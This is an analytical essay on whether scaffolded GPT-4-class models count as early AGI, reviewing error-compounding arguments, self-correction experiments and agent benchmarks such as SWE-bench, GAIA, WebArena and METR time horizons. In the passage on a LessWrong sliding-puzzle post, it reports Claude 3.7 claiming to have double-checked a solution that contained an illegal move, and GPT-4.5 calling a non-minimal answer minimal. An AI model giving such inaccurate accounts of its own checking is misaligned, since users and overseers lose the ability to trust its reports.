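But if a group of agents can be an AGI, it is hard to say what can't. GPT-4 together with a good engineer can do nearly any desk job, and GPT-4 together with every website and everyone who answers questions online can do more. These systems are generally intelligent only because they include people. Without some limit, the claim that GPT-4 is early AGI "as part of a system" becomes true of almost any system, and so uninteresting. Counting only the weights would be too strict, though, because it would exclude the loop that lets the model act at all.

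Zhou and colleagues are probably right that designers can draw the system's boundary in more than one place. A notes file could count as the agent's memory or as an object in its surroundings, and the software would run the same way. But some boundaries are fairer than others for judging general intelligence. Metaculus requires a unified system, which excludes bundles of separate programs. A more general rule would be to fix all the parts before choosing the tasks, and then let nobody outside the system decide which part to use or whether the work is good enough.

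Under this rule, a patchwork of agents would qualify if it could send an unfamiliar task to the right agent without help. GPT-4 with a loop, a notes file and a search tool would also qualify, but the web would count as something the system consults, not as part of it. A scaffold would fail if its builder added a new component for each new benchmark, because the builder would be doing part of the adapting.

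Judging the whole system weakens the case for the agents of 2023. Users had to supervise Auto-GPT, so some of the useful work that people attributed to GPT-4 in a scaffold came from a larger system that included a person. To find out what the software could do on its own, a tester would have to start it, give it no further help, and count every run, including the failures.

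## The case that a scaffolded model still lacks general competence

When Auto-GPT runs without further human help, GPT-4's replies determine most of what happens, including which subtask comes next, whether a web page has answered the question and whether the job is finished. The scaffold's code determines only when to call GPT-4 and what goes into the prompt. Sceptics argue that such a system can't be much more competent than the model inside it, because every call goes to the same weights and another call helps only if it gets something right that an earlier one got wrong.

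Tools are a partial exception, since a search engine or a calculator returns information the model didn't have. But the model still has to choose the search and assess the results. The objection therefore depends largely on how often a GPT-4-class model can tell that its last step was wrong.

### How errors compound

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, has made a mathematical version of this objection since 2023. GPT-4 and its rivals are autoregressive, meaning each token they produce becomes part of the input for the next. Suppose each token has a probability e of taking the text outside the set of correct answers. According to a slide quoted in PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. If e is one in 10,000, a 1,000-token answer is right about 90% of the time, a 10,000-token answer about 37% of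 the time, and a 100,000-token answer almost never.

On his slide, LeCun called the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)". He still saw language models as essentially a dead end in April 2026, according to Brown University's (2026) report on a talk he gave there. His company, AMI Labs, had just raised over $1 billion to build a different kind of system, so he has a stake in the argument, but readers can check the algebra without relying on him.

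The same arithmetic, applied to an agent's steps, gives the 36% success rate for a 20-step job at 95% per step. Adding a verifier that catches 80% of wrong steps, never rejects a correct one and allows one retry would raise that rate to about 79%. Out of 1,000 steps, 950 are right the first time. The verifier catches 40 of the 50 wrong ones, and 38 of those succeed on the retry, so 988 end up right, or 98.8% per step.

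A real verifier may also reject correct steps. Let p be the chance that an attempt is right, c the share of wrong steps that the verifier catches, and r the share of right steps that it rejects. With one retry, the chance that a step ends up right is:

p × [1 + (1 − p)(c − r)]

The gain from checking depends on the difference between c, the share of wrong steps the model catches, and r, the share of right steps it rejects. If the model can't detect its own errors and accepts every step, c and r are both zero and the job still succeeds 36% of the time. Rejecting half of the steps at random gives the same result. If the model catches 20% of wrong steps but rejects 50% of right ones, the success rate falls to about 26%, which is worse than with no checking.

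### When errors are not independent

These calculations assume that errors are independent, meaning that one failure doesn't change the chance of another. LeCun himself has called this a strong assumption, as Sawtell-Rickson (2025) points out in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*. It often fails for agents, which can either strengthen or weaken the sceptics' case.

Retrying helps little if the model makes the same mistake every time. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) cites research that separates systematic errors, such as those caused by a missing fact, from errors that vary between attempts. If half of the errors in the 20-step job were systematic, the verifier described above would raise the success rate to only 54% instead of 79%.

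An error can also cause further errors, because the model generates every later token from text that includes it. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) describes this problem, which is known as exposure bias. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) gives a rough formula for the chance of failure at step t, q(1 + k)^(t−1), where q is the failure rate before any errors and k measures the influence of earlier errors. If both were 5%, the failure rate would rise from 5% at the first step to nearly 13% at the twentieth. The formula is only an intuition, and nobody has fitted it to data. It leaves the 36% unchanged, because a run without errors has no earlier errors to affect it, but it implies that a run becomes harder to rescue once it has gone wrong.

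On the other hand, models sometimes recover from errors. A commenter on *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed* pointed out that a model writing out its reasoning can reach a wrong answer, revise it and end with a correct one. The chance of error then rises and falls, which LeCun's formula doesn't allow. In *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, Miranda (2026) accepts the algebra and rightly says that the open question is whether errors in real systems with verifiers are independent and unrecoverable. An agent can easily recover from a failed search, but an invented price in its notes may never be checked.

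To recover from an error, a model needs more than a faint internal sign of it. *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily* (2024) cites evidence that a model's internal states can reveal errors in the text it is continuing, including its own output. The paper suggests that the model may still continue in the same way, as if its task were to extend a faulty text. A scaffold that receives only the text can't use the internal signal.

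### GPT-4 as its own reviewer

Huang, Chen and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested self-correction in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023). They asked GPT-4 a question, asked it to review its answer, and then asked the question again with the review attached. They did this for up to two rounds.

On 200 school mathematics problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round of reviewing its own answers and to 89% after two. On 200 common-sense questions, it went from 82% to 79.5% and then 80%, a change of four or five questions that could easily be chance. On 100 questions that required several facts, it stayed at 49% after one round and fell to 43% after two. Huang and colleagues also tried three different review prompts on GPT-4 Turbo, and none improved its results.

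GPT-4's high initial accuracy helps explain the mathematics result. It had 191 answers right and nine wrong, so a review could correct at most nine answers but could spoil as many as 191. In the formula above, even a small r lowers accuracy a lot when p is high. The weaker GPT-3.5 also changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse.

Earlier papers reported large gains from self-correction. Huang and colleagues found that some of these systems used the answer key to decide when to stop, so a review could never make a correct answer wrong. When they gave GPT-4 the same help, its scores rose to 97.5%, 85.5% and 59%. In another case, the task was to write sentences using every concept on a long list, but the first prompt left out part of these instructions. With a clearer first prompt, GPT-3.5 covered 81.8% of the concepts without a review and 75.1% with one.

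Using several copies of a model doesn't avoid the problem. Three copies of GPT-3.5 that debated their answers for two rounds produced nine responses in total and scored 83% on the mathematics problems, while a majority vote among nine separate responses scored 88.2%.

*Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (2024) disputes this finding. Huang and colleagues also limit their claim to reasoning, and accept that models can often judge whether a reply is offensive or in the wrong style. Still, an agent deciding whether its last step worked usually needs the kind of judgement that GPT-4 lacked in these tests.

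### Guessing with a reliable checker

In *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University compared GPT-4's checking of answers with that of ordinary software (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024). The group used four tasks in which a short program can check any answer: the Game of 24, which involves combining four numbers with arithmetic to make 24; graph colouring, which requires giving linked points different colours; Blocksworld, which involves restacking blocks by moving one at a time; and a version of Blocksworld with misleading names for the actions.

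GPT-4 attempted 100 problems of each kind. In the self-checking version, it proposed an answer, criticised it in a separate call and tried again, for up to 15 rounds. In other versions, an error-free program checked the answers.

| Task | One answer | GPT-4 checks itself | Program replies only "right" or "wrong" | Up to 25 fresh tries, no feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 36% | 42% |
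| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 38% | 44% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 60% | 72% |
| Renamed Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 10% | 14% |

In the last column, GPT-4 received the same prompt each time, and the program picked a correct answer if there was one. Since this worked at least as well as telling the model that its last answer was wrong, Stechly and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 was mainly useful for generating ideas. More detailed feedback did help considerably in Blocksworld, where naming the first mistake raised the score to 87%.

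The error rates explain much of the pattern. In graph colouring, GPT-4 rejected 93.5% of wrong answers but also 95.8% of right ones, so its verdicts barely distinguished between them. In Blocksworld, it rejected 81% of wrong plans and only 15% of right ones, and self-checking helped. With one retry, the formula above predicts a rise from 40% to 56%, close to the actual 55%, though the match is partly luck because the actual runs could continue well beyond one retry.

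In a separate test on the Game of 24, GPT-4 accepted only about 10% of wrong answers. But if 95% of its answers are wrong, as they were in the main experiment, more than two-thirds of the answers it accepts will be wrong. An agent most needs a checker when the model producing the answers is weak, but the checker then has to be very accurate.

These results also show that GPT-4's errors were far from independent. If every graph-colouring attempt had an independent 16% chance of success, 25 attempts would solve almost 99% of the problems, but they solved 44%. GPT-4 kept failing on some problems however often it tried, which limits what a scaffold can gain by calling it again.

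### Planning with and without help

*On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2023), an earlier study from the same group, looked more closely at planning. With one worked example in the prompt, GPT-4 solved 34% of 600 Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks and 14% of 200 problems about moving packages by truck and aeroplane. Of 50 people who each tried one Blocksworld problem, 39 (78%) solved it.

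Valmeekam and colleagues then renamed the actions, so that "pickup" became "attack" and "unstack" became "feast". The prompt still explained what each action did, and the change makes no difference to conventional planning software. Without a worked example, GPT-4's score fell from 210 out of 600 to 1. This is strong evidence that it relied on familiar word associations rather than just working out the consequences of the rules. People would probably find the renamed puzzle harder too, but they were tested only on the ordinary version.

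GPT-4 did much better when a program called VAL checked its plans and pointed out errors. For each kind of problem, the researchers took 50 cases that GPT-4 had failed and sent it VAL's comments for up to 15 rounds. GPT-4 then solved 82% of the Blocksworld cases, 70% of the package cases and 10% of the renamed ones. If the 50 Blocksworld failures were typical, GPT-4 with VAL would solve about 88% of all Blocksworld problems. That is a higher rate than the 50 people achieved without such help.

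A scaffolded GPT-4 could therefore plan fairly well on a familiar kind of problem. But VAL needs a formal description of every action and its effects, and a conventional planner with the same description can solve these puzzles without a language model. One such planner needed about nine search steps for Blocksworld when it started from a GPT-4 plan, compared with 16 when it started from nothing. On the renamed puzzles, starting from GPT-4's plans saved no steps.

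*LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024) presents the group's general proposal. In an LLM-Modulo system, the language model suggests plans and external checkers decide which to accept. Supporters of this design accept scaffolds, but they want the scaffold to supply the judgement, which Auto-GPT left mostly to GPT-4.

Others think better prompts can achieve much of this. Sel, Jia and Jin (2025) report in *LLMs Can Plan Only If We Tell Them* that a prompting method called AoT+ beat both earlier methods and human baselines on standard planning tests, with no external checker. If so, the low scores of 2023 were partly due to how researchers prompted the models. However, someone still has to tell the model how to plan, as the paper's title indicates.

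### How much the examples matter

Many agents used ReAct, a prompting method from 2022. The prompt contains worked examples in which short written "thoughts" alternate with actions, and the model continues in the same style. In *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*, Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024) changed the examples to find out which parts mattered. Each model attempted 60 jobs in AlfWorld, a text game about household jobs such as finding a spray bottle and putting it in the bathroom.

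| Change to the two examples | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.3% | 56.6% |
| All the thoughts come before the first action | 43.3% | 50% |
| A stock phrase replaces the thoughts | 36.6% | 30% |
| Synonyms replace the names of objects | 13.3% | 50% |
| One example shows a different kind of job | 16.6% | 60% |
| Both examples show a different kind of job | 0% | 6.6% |

Verma and colleagues conclude that the content of the thoughts hardly matters. That fits the results for GPT-4, which did better with the stock phrase, but not those for Claude 3 Opus, which dropped from 34 jobs to 18. The effect of synonyms on GPT-4 is also uncertain, because it amounts to only six jobs.

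The last row is much more convincing. Both models nearly or completely failed when neither example matched the job, even though different jobs in the game share up to 80% of their actions. In a further test, GPT-3.5's success rate fell from 52% to 9% when it was given examples of putting one object somewhere and then had to put two there.

This is a serious problem for a general-purpose scaffold, because its designer can't include an example of every job. If the user has to supply the example, the user is doing part of the adapting.

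### Familiar problems and new ones

Gary Marcus, who disputed the Noema essay's claims in 2023, thinks such failures follow from how neural networks learn. In a talk that R&D World reported in 2026, he said that these systems often struggle with material unlike their training data, a problem he had written about in 1998. His recent examples include systems that can't label the parts of an elephant or that draw five hands when asked for three. He also argues that the mind has parts that work in different ways, and he favours hybrid systems over a single large model.

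In Auto-GPT, the planner, the worker and the critic were all GPT-4 with different prompts, so on Marcus's view they would share the same weaknesses. A scaffold that combined GPT-4 with VAL would be much closer to the hybrid he recommends.

A 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs*, makes a similar case with newer models. Its author gave several of them a sliding puzzle on a three-by-three board. Claude 3.7 wrote in its reasoning that it had double-checked the solution several times, but the solution included an illegal move and pieces that vanished. GPT-4.5 gave a 30-move answer and called it minimal, but an online solver needed only 15. In another example, o1 repeatedly lost at noughts and crosses to the same strategy.

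The author accepts that developers could easily train models to do these tasks, and says that later success on them would provide "zero evidence" of progress towards AGI. On this view, the failures matter because so much other training had not enabled the models to work the puzzles out. The position is coherent, since a fix for one puzzle needn't help with the next. But it makes the claim hard to test, and critics would have to keep finding new simple failures to support it.

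One detail in the post favours scaffolds. When the author first asked Claude how to solve such puzzles in general, it described a suitable search method, and then wrote and ran a program that found the 15-move solution. A general-purpose scaffold could prompt the model for a method before every task. This would help the model use its existing knowledge but wouldn't add to it.

In *A Bear Case*, another LessWrong post from 2025, Thane Ruthenis argues that language models succeed on problems close to ones in their training data by using memorised "templates". Genuine agency, he says, means staying on target even when a task becomes much more complicated than any template. He says people have built "ever more contrived agency scaffolds that yield ~no improvement", and he takes the need for them as evidence that the models don't have even the beginnings of general intelligence. If they did, he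 argues, "the most naïve AutoGPT setup circa early 2023 would've elicited it".

Auto-GPT's failure shows that GPT-4 was not reliable enough for that scaffold, but it doesn't establish whether GPT-4 lacked agency altogether. In a crude loop, a model that succeeds at 95% of steps completes a 50-step job 8% of the time, while one that succeeds at 99% completes it 61% of the time. The first would look hopeless and the second fairly capable, though they might differ only in reliability. Auto-GPT's context window also filled up after a few steps.

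The claim of "~no improvement" is also too strong. Self-checking raised GPT-4's Blocksworld score from 40% to 55%, and a good external checker raised it to 87%. Ruthenis also predicted that GPT-5 would improve on GPT-4.5 even less than GPT-4.5 had on GPT-4. GPT-5 scores almost 24 points above GPT-4 on Epoch AI's index, and scores on the index have risen further since. He had already said that benchmark gains would be meaningless, so he need not accept this as a refutation, but others can reasonably count it against him.

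### Many tasks come with a checker

Defenders of scaffolds can answer that agents seldom need the model's opinion of its own work. A compiler rejects invalid code, tests show whether a program does what it should, and a search can confirm that a price appears on a supplier's page. Huang and colleagues agree that running code can verify it perfectly when tests fully specify what the program should do, and that the error messages help the model repair it. *Can Language Models Perform Robust Reasoning in Chain-of-thought Prompting with Noisy Rationales?* (2024) groups such outside feedback by whether it comes from people, tools or other models.

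In the formula above, even an imperfect check improves the chance of success if it rejects wrong steps more often than right ones. Stechly and colleagues expect real systems to use many partial critics, each testing one aspect of a plan.

This is a good reply for programming, and it helps explain why coding agents became useful before most other kinds. It is weaker as a reply about *general* competence, because tests cover only what somebody thought to test, and no program can check whether a market report has missed the most important competitor or whether an agent has pursued the wrong goal. A scaffolded GPT-4 that works well wherever a checker exists is competent at a wide range of tasks, but which tasks those are depends on which checkers exist.

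### People need checks too

General intelligence can't require perfect self-correction, because people also make mistakes that they don't notice. Eleven of the 50 volunteers failed at Blocksworld, and writers rely on editors to catch errors they miss. When Valmeekam and colleagues gave another 48 people GPT-4's suggested plans, three accepted a wrong suggestion, and the group did no better than people without suggestions.

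Ruthenis considers this comparison invalid. He says people are better at some subjects than others, but a person who can do one task can usually do a very similar one, while a language model may fail at it. The results for the renamed blocks and the household job with two objects support him, at least for the models of 2023 and 2024. People can also invent a check for an unfamiliar job, such as adding up a column of figures in the opposite direction. GPT-4 could suggest such checks when asked, but its results as a reviewer give little reason to think it would carry them out reliably.

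### Models that correct themselves better

The last reply is that the experiments are old. The reasoning models that followed GPT-4 often go back and revise a step before they answer. Miranda points out that if a model can recover from an error, (1 − e)ⁿ no longer describes its chance of success. In 2026, Greg Brockman of OpenAI told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz, in discussing a forthcoming model, that with better initial training a model learns from its mistakes faster and makes fewer of them.

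Brockman was promoting his company's product and gave no measurements. The sliding puzzle shows that a reasoning model's claim to have checked its work was not always reliable in early 2025. The growth in time horizons is better evidence, since newer systems complete far longer jobs than GPT-4 could. But they might do so by correcting errors better or by making fewer in the first place. Without correcting any errors, a system with a 95% success rate per step has an even chance of completing about 13 steps in a row, and raising the rate to 99% extends that to about 69.

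Either way, the improvement comes largely from stronger core models. A 2026 scaffold would give GPT-4 better tools and more external checks, but its weights would be the same. So where there is no external check, GPT-4 would still have to review its own work with the judgement that Huang and colleagues tested in 2023.

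## How far scaffolds carried GPT-4-class models in tests

GPT-4's weakness as its own reviewer doesn't settle how much a scaffold can add, because most scaffolds also break a job into steps, supply tools and discard bad options. Researchers can measure the effect by changing only the scaffold or only the model, but either comparison can mislead without the other. In one experiment, GPT-4 solved 4% of a set of puzzles by writing out its reasoning and 74% in a search scaffold. GPT-3.5 solved only 19% in the same scaffold, so GPT-4's high score depended on the model as well as the scaffold.

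### Search on the Game of 24

*Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023) reports these figures for 100 fairly hard rounds of the Game of 24, a puzzle in which the player must make 24 from four numbers. Given 4, 9, 10 and 13, GPT-4 first proposes single equations, such as 13 − 9 = 4, which leaves 4, 4 and 10. In further calls, it rates whether the remaining numbers can still make 24 ("sure", "maybe" or "impossible"). The scaffold collects three ratings for each option, keeps the best five options and repeats the process with the numbers left in each. The next equation could be 10 − 4 = 6, and the last 4 × 6 = 24.

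| Core model | Immediate answer | Written reasoning | Tree search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 6% | 3% | 19% |
| GPT-4 | 7.3% | 4% | 74% |

The two models score almost the same without the search, but GPT-4 leads by 55 points with it, presumably because it is much better at proposing and rating partial solutions, a skill that hardly affects a single attempt. When GPT-4 wrote out its reasoning without the search, about 60% of its attempts had already failed after the first equation, and it had no way to go back.

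Extra computation explains only part of the gain. Yao and colleagues had GPT-4 write out its reasoning 100 times for each puzzle and counted the puzzle as solved if any attempt was right. GPT-4 solved 49% of the puzzles this way. The tree search solved more, even though it wasn't told which answers were correct.

This result can be reconciled with the finding by Stechly and colleagues that GPT-4's score on the same game fell from 5% to 3% when it checked its own answers, because the tree search requires simpler judgments. Seeing that 1, 2 and 3 are too small to make 24 is easier than reviewing a finished answer, and a rating only has to be good enough to keep one workable option among the best five. Yao and colleagues also chose the size of each step to suit the puzzle and gave the model worked examples, so their scaffold was task-specific.

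A more generic version of the scaffold had GPT-4 write five strategies, vote for the best, write five solutions based on it and vote again. Accuracy rose from 86% to 90% on school mathematics and from 82% to 83% on a set of common-sense questions. Mathematics had little room for improvement, but the scaffold gained only one of the 18 points available on the common-sense questions.

On small crosswords, a search scaffold raised the share of correct words from about 16% to 60%, but it completed only four of 20 puzzles. GPT-4 sometimes rejected correct but obsolete words, such as "agend", which it took for a misspelling of "agenda".

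Researchers still test search scaffolds on the Game of 24, as *Framework of Thoughts* (2026) does. But a short program can solve every round by trying all the combinations, so a high score is weak evidence of general competence.

### Repairing software

SWE-bench is closer to paid work. It consists of 2,294 problem reports from 12 popular Python projects, and a system succeeds if its change to the code passes the project's tests. In the simplest set-up, a search program picks the most relevant files, and the model reads them and writes a fix in one go. GPT-4 Turbo solved 1.31% of the tasks this way.

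*SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) put the same model in a loop with commands designed for it. The file viewer shows at most 100 lines at a time. If a change introduces a syntax error, the editor rejects it and displays the error. The scaffold also shortens old results to a single line to save room in the context window. With this scaffold, GPT-4 Turbo solved 286 tasks, or 12.47%, at an average cost of $1.59 per solved task, up from $0.13.

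A subset of 300 tasks shows where the gain came from.

| Scaffold | GPT-4 Turbo | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieved files, one reply | 2.67% | 4.33% |
| Loop with an ordinary command line | 11% | not reported |
| SWE-agent | 18% | 13% |

More than half of GPT-4 Turbo's improvement came from the basic loop, which let it try a command, see the result and try again. The special commands added another seven points, but only when they suited the model. Without the editor, the score fell to 10.3%. When the search tool showed results one at a time, the agent tended to look through every match until it used up its budget or context window. It scored 12% with that tool, worse than the 15.7% it scored with no special search tool.

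Which of these two GPT-4-class models did better on this benchmark also depended on the scaffold. Claude 3 Opus did better with retrieved files, while GPT-4 Turbo did better in SWE-agent, which Yang and colleagues had developed for GPT-4 Turbo.

GPT-4-class models scored higher in later scaffolds, but on a different set of tasks. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, lists GPT-4o at 23.2% in SWE-agent and 38.8% in Agentless. These figures are for SWE-bench Verified, a smaller set of tasks that people had checked, so they aren't comparable with the 12.47%. Barbaste and colleagues describe Agentless as running a fixed sequence of locating the fault, repairing it and validating the repair, so it isn't really an agent. GPT-4o therefore did better in the scaffold that left it fewer decisions, which is evidence of its programming ability but doesn't help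 the case for it as an autonomous agent.

Stronger core models made a bigger difference. The survey lists Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 52.8% and Claude Opus 4.5 at 76.8% in mini-SWE-agent, the program of about 100 lines. Opus 4.5 in this very simple scaffold solved nearly twice as many tasks as GPT-4o did in its best scaffold.

Developers reported many of these scores themselves. OpenAI audited the benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, in February 2026 and, as The Decoder reported, wanted to retire it. The audit found that frontier models had seen some of the problems in training and that many of the problems it examined had tests that rejected correct fixes. If newer models partly remember the answers, the gap between Opus 4.5 and GPT-4o is probably somewhat smaller than it looks.

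### Questions for a general assistant

Early AGI would need to be competent at many kinds of work, not just software repair. *GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) contains 466 questions that are easy for people but take several steps. Level 1 questions need at most one tool and about five steps. One asks how many people enrolled in a particular clinical trial, according to a US government website. Level 2 questions usually take five to ten steps and a combination of tools. One Level 3 question requires the system to identify two astronauts in a NASA photograph, then find which member of one astronaut's training group spent the least time in space.

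People answered 92% of the questions in the GAIA benchmark correctly, and GPT-4 with plugins answered about 15%. GPT-4's score overstates what the software did alone, because a person chose the plugins for each question. Mialon and colleagues, who included LeCun and a developer from the Auto-GPT project, saw GAIA as a test of progress towards AGI. They thought a system that solved it would arguably be "Competent" on Google DeepMind's AGI scale, one level above ChatGPT.

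GAIA also provides one of the few measurements of Auto-GPT itself. *MMAC-Copilot* (2024) compares several systems on the 300 questions whose answers Mialon and colleagues kept private.

| System | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 1.9% | 0% | 4% |
| Auto-GPT with GPT-4 | 15.1% | 0.6% | 0% | 5% |
| GPT-4 with hand-picked plugins | 30.3% | 9.7% | 0% | 14.6% |
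| FRIDAY with GPT-4 | 40.9% | 20.1% | 6.1% | 24.3% |
| People | 93.9% | 91.8% | 87.3% | 91% |

Auto-GPT answered 15 questions and GPT-4 alone answered 12, a difference that could easily be chance. On the harder Level 2 questions, Auto-GPT's loop seems to have hurt slightly more than it helped. FRIDAY, an agent from early 2024, answered about six times as many questions as GPT-4 alone, which is strong evidence that the first scaffolds left much of GPT-4's ability unused. FRIDAY clearly remained very far below people, though, especially on the long Level 3 questions.

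By October 2025, systems had closed much of that gap. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), a project that runs many models under common conditions, ranks Claude Opus 4 first, at 64.8% on GAIA's 165 public questions. GPT-4.1 scored 50.3% in one scaffold and 49.7% in another, a difference of one question. GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, is too recent and probably too strong to count as GPT-4-class, but like GPT-4-class models, it doesn't reason at length before answering. Its score suggests that a good scaffold could raise GPT-4o's score well above FRIDAY's, though the public questions may be easier for models that have seen them in training.

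### GPT-4o in recent web scaffolds

The clearest evidence about a GPT-4-class model in a recent scaffold comes from web-browsing tests. *WebArena* (2023) tested agents on 812 tasks using working copies of websites, including a shop, a forum, a map service and a site for managing code. The best GPT-4 agent completed 14.41% of the tasks, compared with 78.24% for people.

In December 2025, *WebOperator*, by Dihan, Hashem and colleagues, reported that GPT-4o completed 54.6% of the tasks in its scaffold. If we treat GPT-4 and GPT-4o as equivalent, better scaffolding closed about 63% of the gap between the 2023 agent's completion rate and people's.

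Most web agents act on the current page and move on, so one wrong click can leave them stuck. WebOperator instead keeps a tree of the pages it has reached and the actions it hasn't tried. At each page, GPT-4o proposes several actions from differently worded prompts. Ordinary code removes impossible ones, such as clicking a disabled button, and merges duplicates. A reward model then scores the remaining actions by their estimated usefulness.

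When another branch looks better, the scaffold goes back to it. It first replays the route in a second browser tab and compares each page with a stored copy, so that a failed replay can't disturb the main session. The scaffold delays actions that can't be undone, such as submitting an order, for as long as it can. It also monitors the browser's network traffic to detect whether an action has changed data on the server. If one has, it discards the old tree and starts a new one from the current page.

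None of this involves answers to particular tasks, and much of it would help on any website. WebOperator is therefore general-purpose within web browsing, though useless outside it. It also compensates for the weakness that sceptics point to, because the software rather than GPT-4o keeps track of where to return after a mistake. However, the reward model supplies some of the judgement. By late 2025, researchers had also been designing agents around these 812 tasks for more than two years, so WebOperator would probably score lower on tasks that nobody had designed for.

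*WebNavigator* (2026) goes further by exploring each site before the test. A program clicks through the site without using a language model, saving a picture of every page and recording which page each action leads to. During a task, the core model describes the page it needs, such as one for editing product information. The scaffold retrieves pages that look like a match, a model picks one from their pictures, and ordinary code follows the shortest route to it.

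On tasks that involve more than one site, this scaffold succeeded 50% of the time with GPT-4o, about double the previous best under the same conditions. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, a reasoning model from 2025, it succeeded 72.9% of the time. The scaffold and the stronger model each added roughly 23 to 25 points. The success rates fit a set of 48 tasks, on which the two models' results would differ by only 11 tasks, so the exact split between scaffold and model deserves little weight.

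The WebNavigator paper compares the map to a human expert's knowledge of a familiar system. The comparison is partly fair, but human experts build that knowledge themselves and can also learn to use a different kind of tool, while GPT-4o received its map from a program that works only on websites.

WebArena is now an old benchmark. *ColorBrowserAgent* (2026) reached 71.2% in January 2026, only seven points below the original human score. Some researchers have moved to WebArena-Verified, which has audited tasks and more reliable scoring, according to *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026). On *WebArena-Pro* (2026), a harder successor, Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code and GPT-6.1 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's coding harness, share the top score of 62.3%. Both harnesses were built for programming, so a 2026 frontier model evidently doesn't need a special web scaffold to do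 fairly well on web tasks.

### Time horizons

Percentages on different benchmarks are hard to compare, but METR's time horizon provides a common scale. METR has skilled people do a set of software and research tasks and records how long they take. It then runs an AI system on the same tasks and fits a curve showing how its success rate falls as the tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts the system will succeed half the time. A one-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a skilled person an hour, though the system itself may finish them in minutes or fail after a long time.

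METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) puts GPT-4's time horizon at about 3.5 minutes. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview with a time horizon of "at least 16 hours". That is at least 274 times as long, or about eight doublings in three years.

The upper figure is only a rough lower limit, because METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable when its present task set has so few long tasks. Shorter horizons also have wide margins of error. METR estimated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes. Zhu and Cai add that the tasks are comparatively clean and that many employers would need more than 50% reliability. These are good reasons not to read 16 hours as two working days of unsupervised office work. They hardly affect the comparison with GPT-4, because measurement error could not plausibly account for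 the gap between 3.5 minutes and several hours.

METR has mostly used simple scaffolds. One is a plain ReAct loop. Another, Triframe, gets a strategy from an advisor, generates several possible actions, and uses other calls to the model to rate them. METR developed Triframe for o1-preview, so GPT-4 and the later models didn't all run in the same scaffold. Still, most of the eight doublings must have come from the core models, because elaborate scaffolding was never the main thing that changed.

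### Product harnesses against simple loops

A blog post called *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* disputes this picture. It argues that much of the recent improvement in real-world ability came from Claude Code and Codex, which METR's chart leaves out, and that METR's own software is "almost certainly worse". Someone evidently from METR pointed out in a reply under the post that the group had tested both Claude Code and Codex.

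The latest of these tests, METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), compared the product harnesses with whichever of METR's own scaffolds seemed to suit each model better. Claude Opus 4.5 ran in Claude Code and ReAct, and GPT-5 ran in Codex and Triframe. To judge whether the differences could be chance, METR repeatedly drew random samples from its results and recalculated the time horizons. Claude Code produced a longer horizon than ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, about the share expected if the two worked equally well. Codex produced a longer horizon than Triframe in only 14.5%.

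METR looked for errors that might explain the result. It rescored some correct answers that the software had rejected over spaces or line breaks. It also raised Claude Code's token budget from 8 million to 32 million, but the horizon barely changed. Some failures did reflect a mismatch with the test setting. GPT-5 in Codex offered further help when there was no user, and Opus 4.5 in Claude Code sometimes completed every item on its plan even after it became clear that the plan was poor.

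Both sides may be partly right. People using Claude Code usually answer its questions and correct its course, and a harness can make that work much easier without extending what the model can do alone. But calling a system early AGI is a claim about what the software can do on its own, so METR's result is more relevant. That result covers only two models and mostly technical tasks, so it doesn't rule out larger effects with other models or tasks.

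Other researchers have found scaffold effects of very different sizes. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of a harder software benchmark in a standard scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code. It also cites a difference of nearly 48 points for one model on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. *PolyWorkBench* (2026), which tests long office tasks in several languages, ran each of its models in four harnesses. In *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses*, Pan, Zou and colleagues (2026) used the same small model, GPT-5.4-mini, throughout and varied how they implemented its harness.

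| Core model | Tasks | Worst harness | Best harness | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Multilingual office work | 69.8% | 92.3% | *PolyWorkBench* |
| GLM-5.1 | Multilingual office work | 78.1% | 79.0% | *PolyWorkBench* |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Command-line tasks | 36.0% | 57.3% | Pan and colleagues |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Desktop applications | 46.3% | 47.9% | Pan and colleagues |

The worst harness in the command-line test was one that another group had automatically optimised for Claude Opus 4.6 on the same benchmark. When Pan and colleagues replaced its code with a short written description of the same policy and let GPT-5.4-mini follow it in Codex, the model scored 21 points higher. If a harness tuned to one 2026 model can hold back another this much, a new harness might hold back an older model such as GPT-4o even more.

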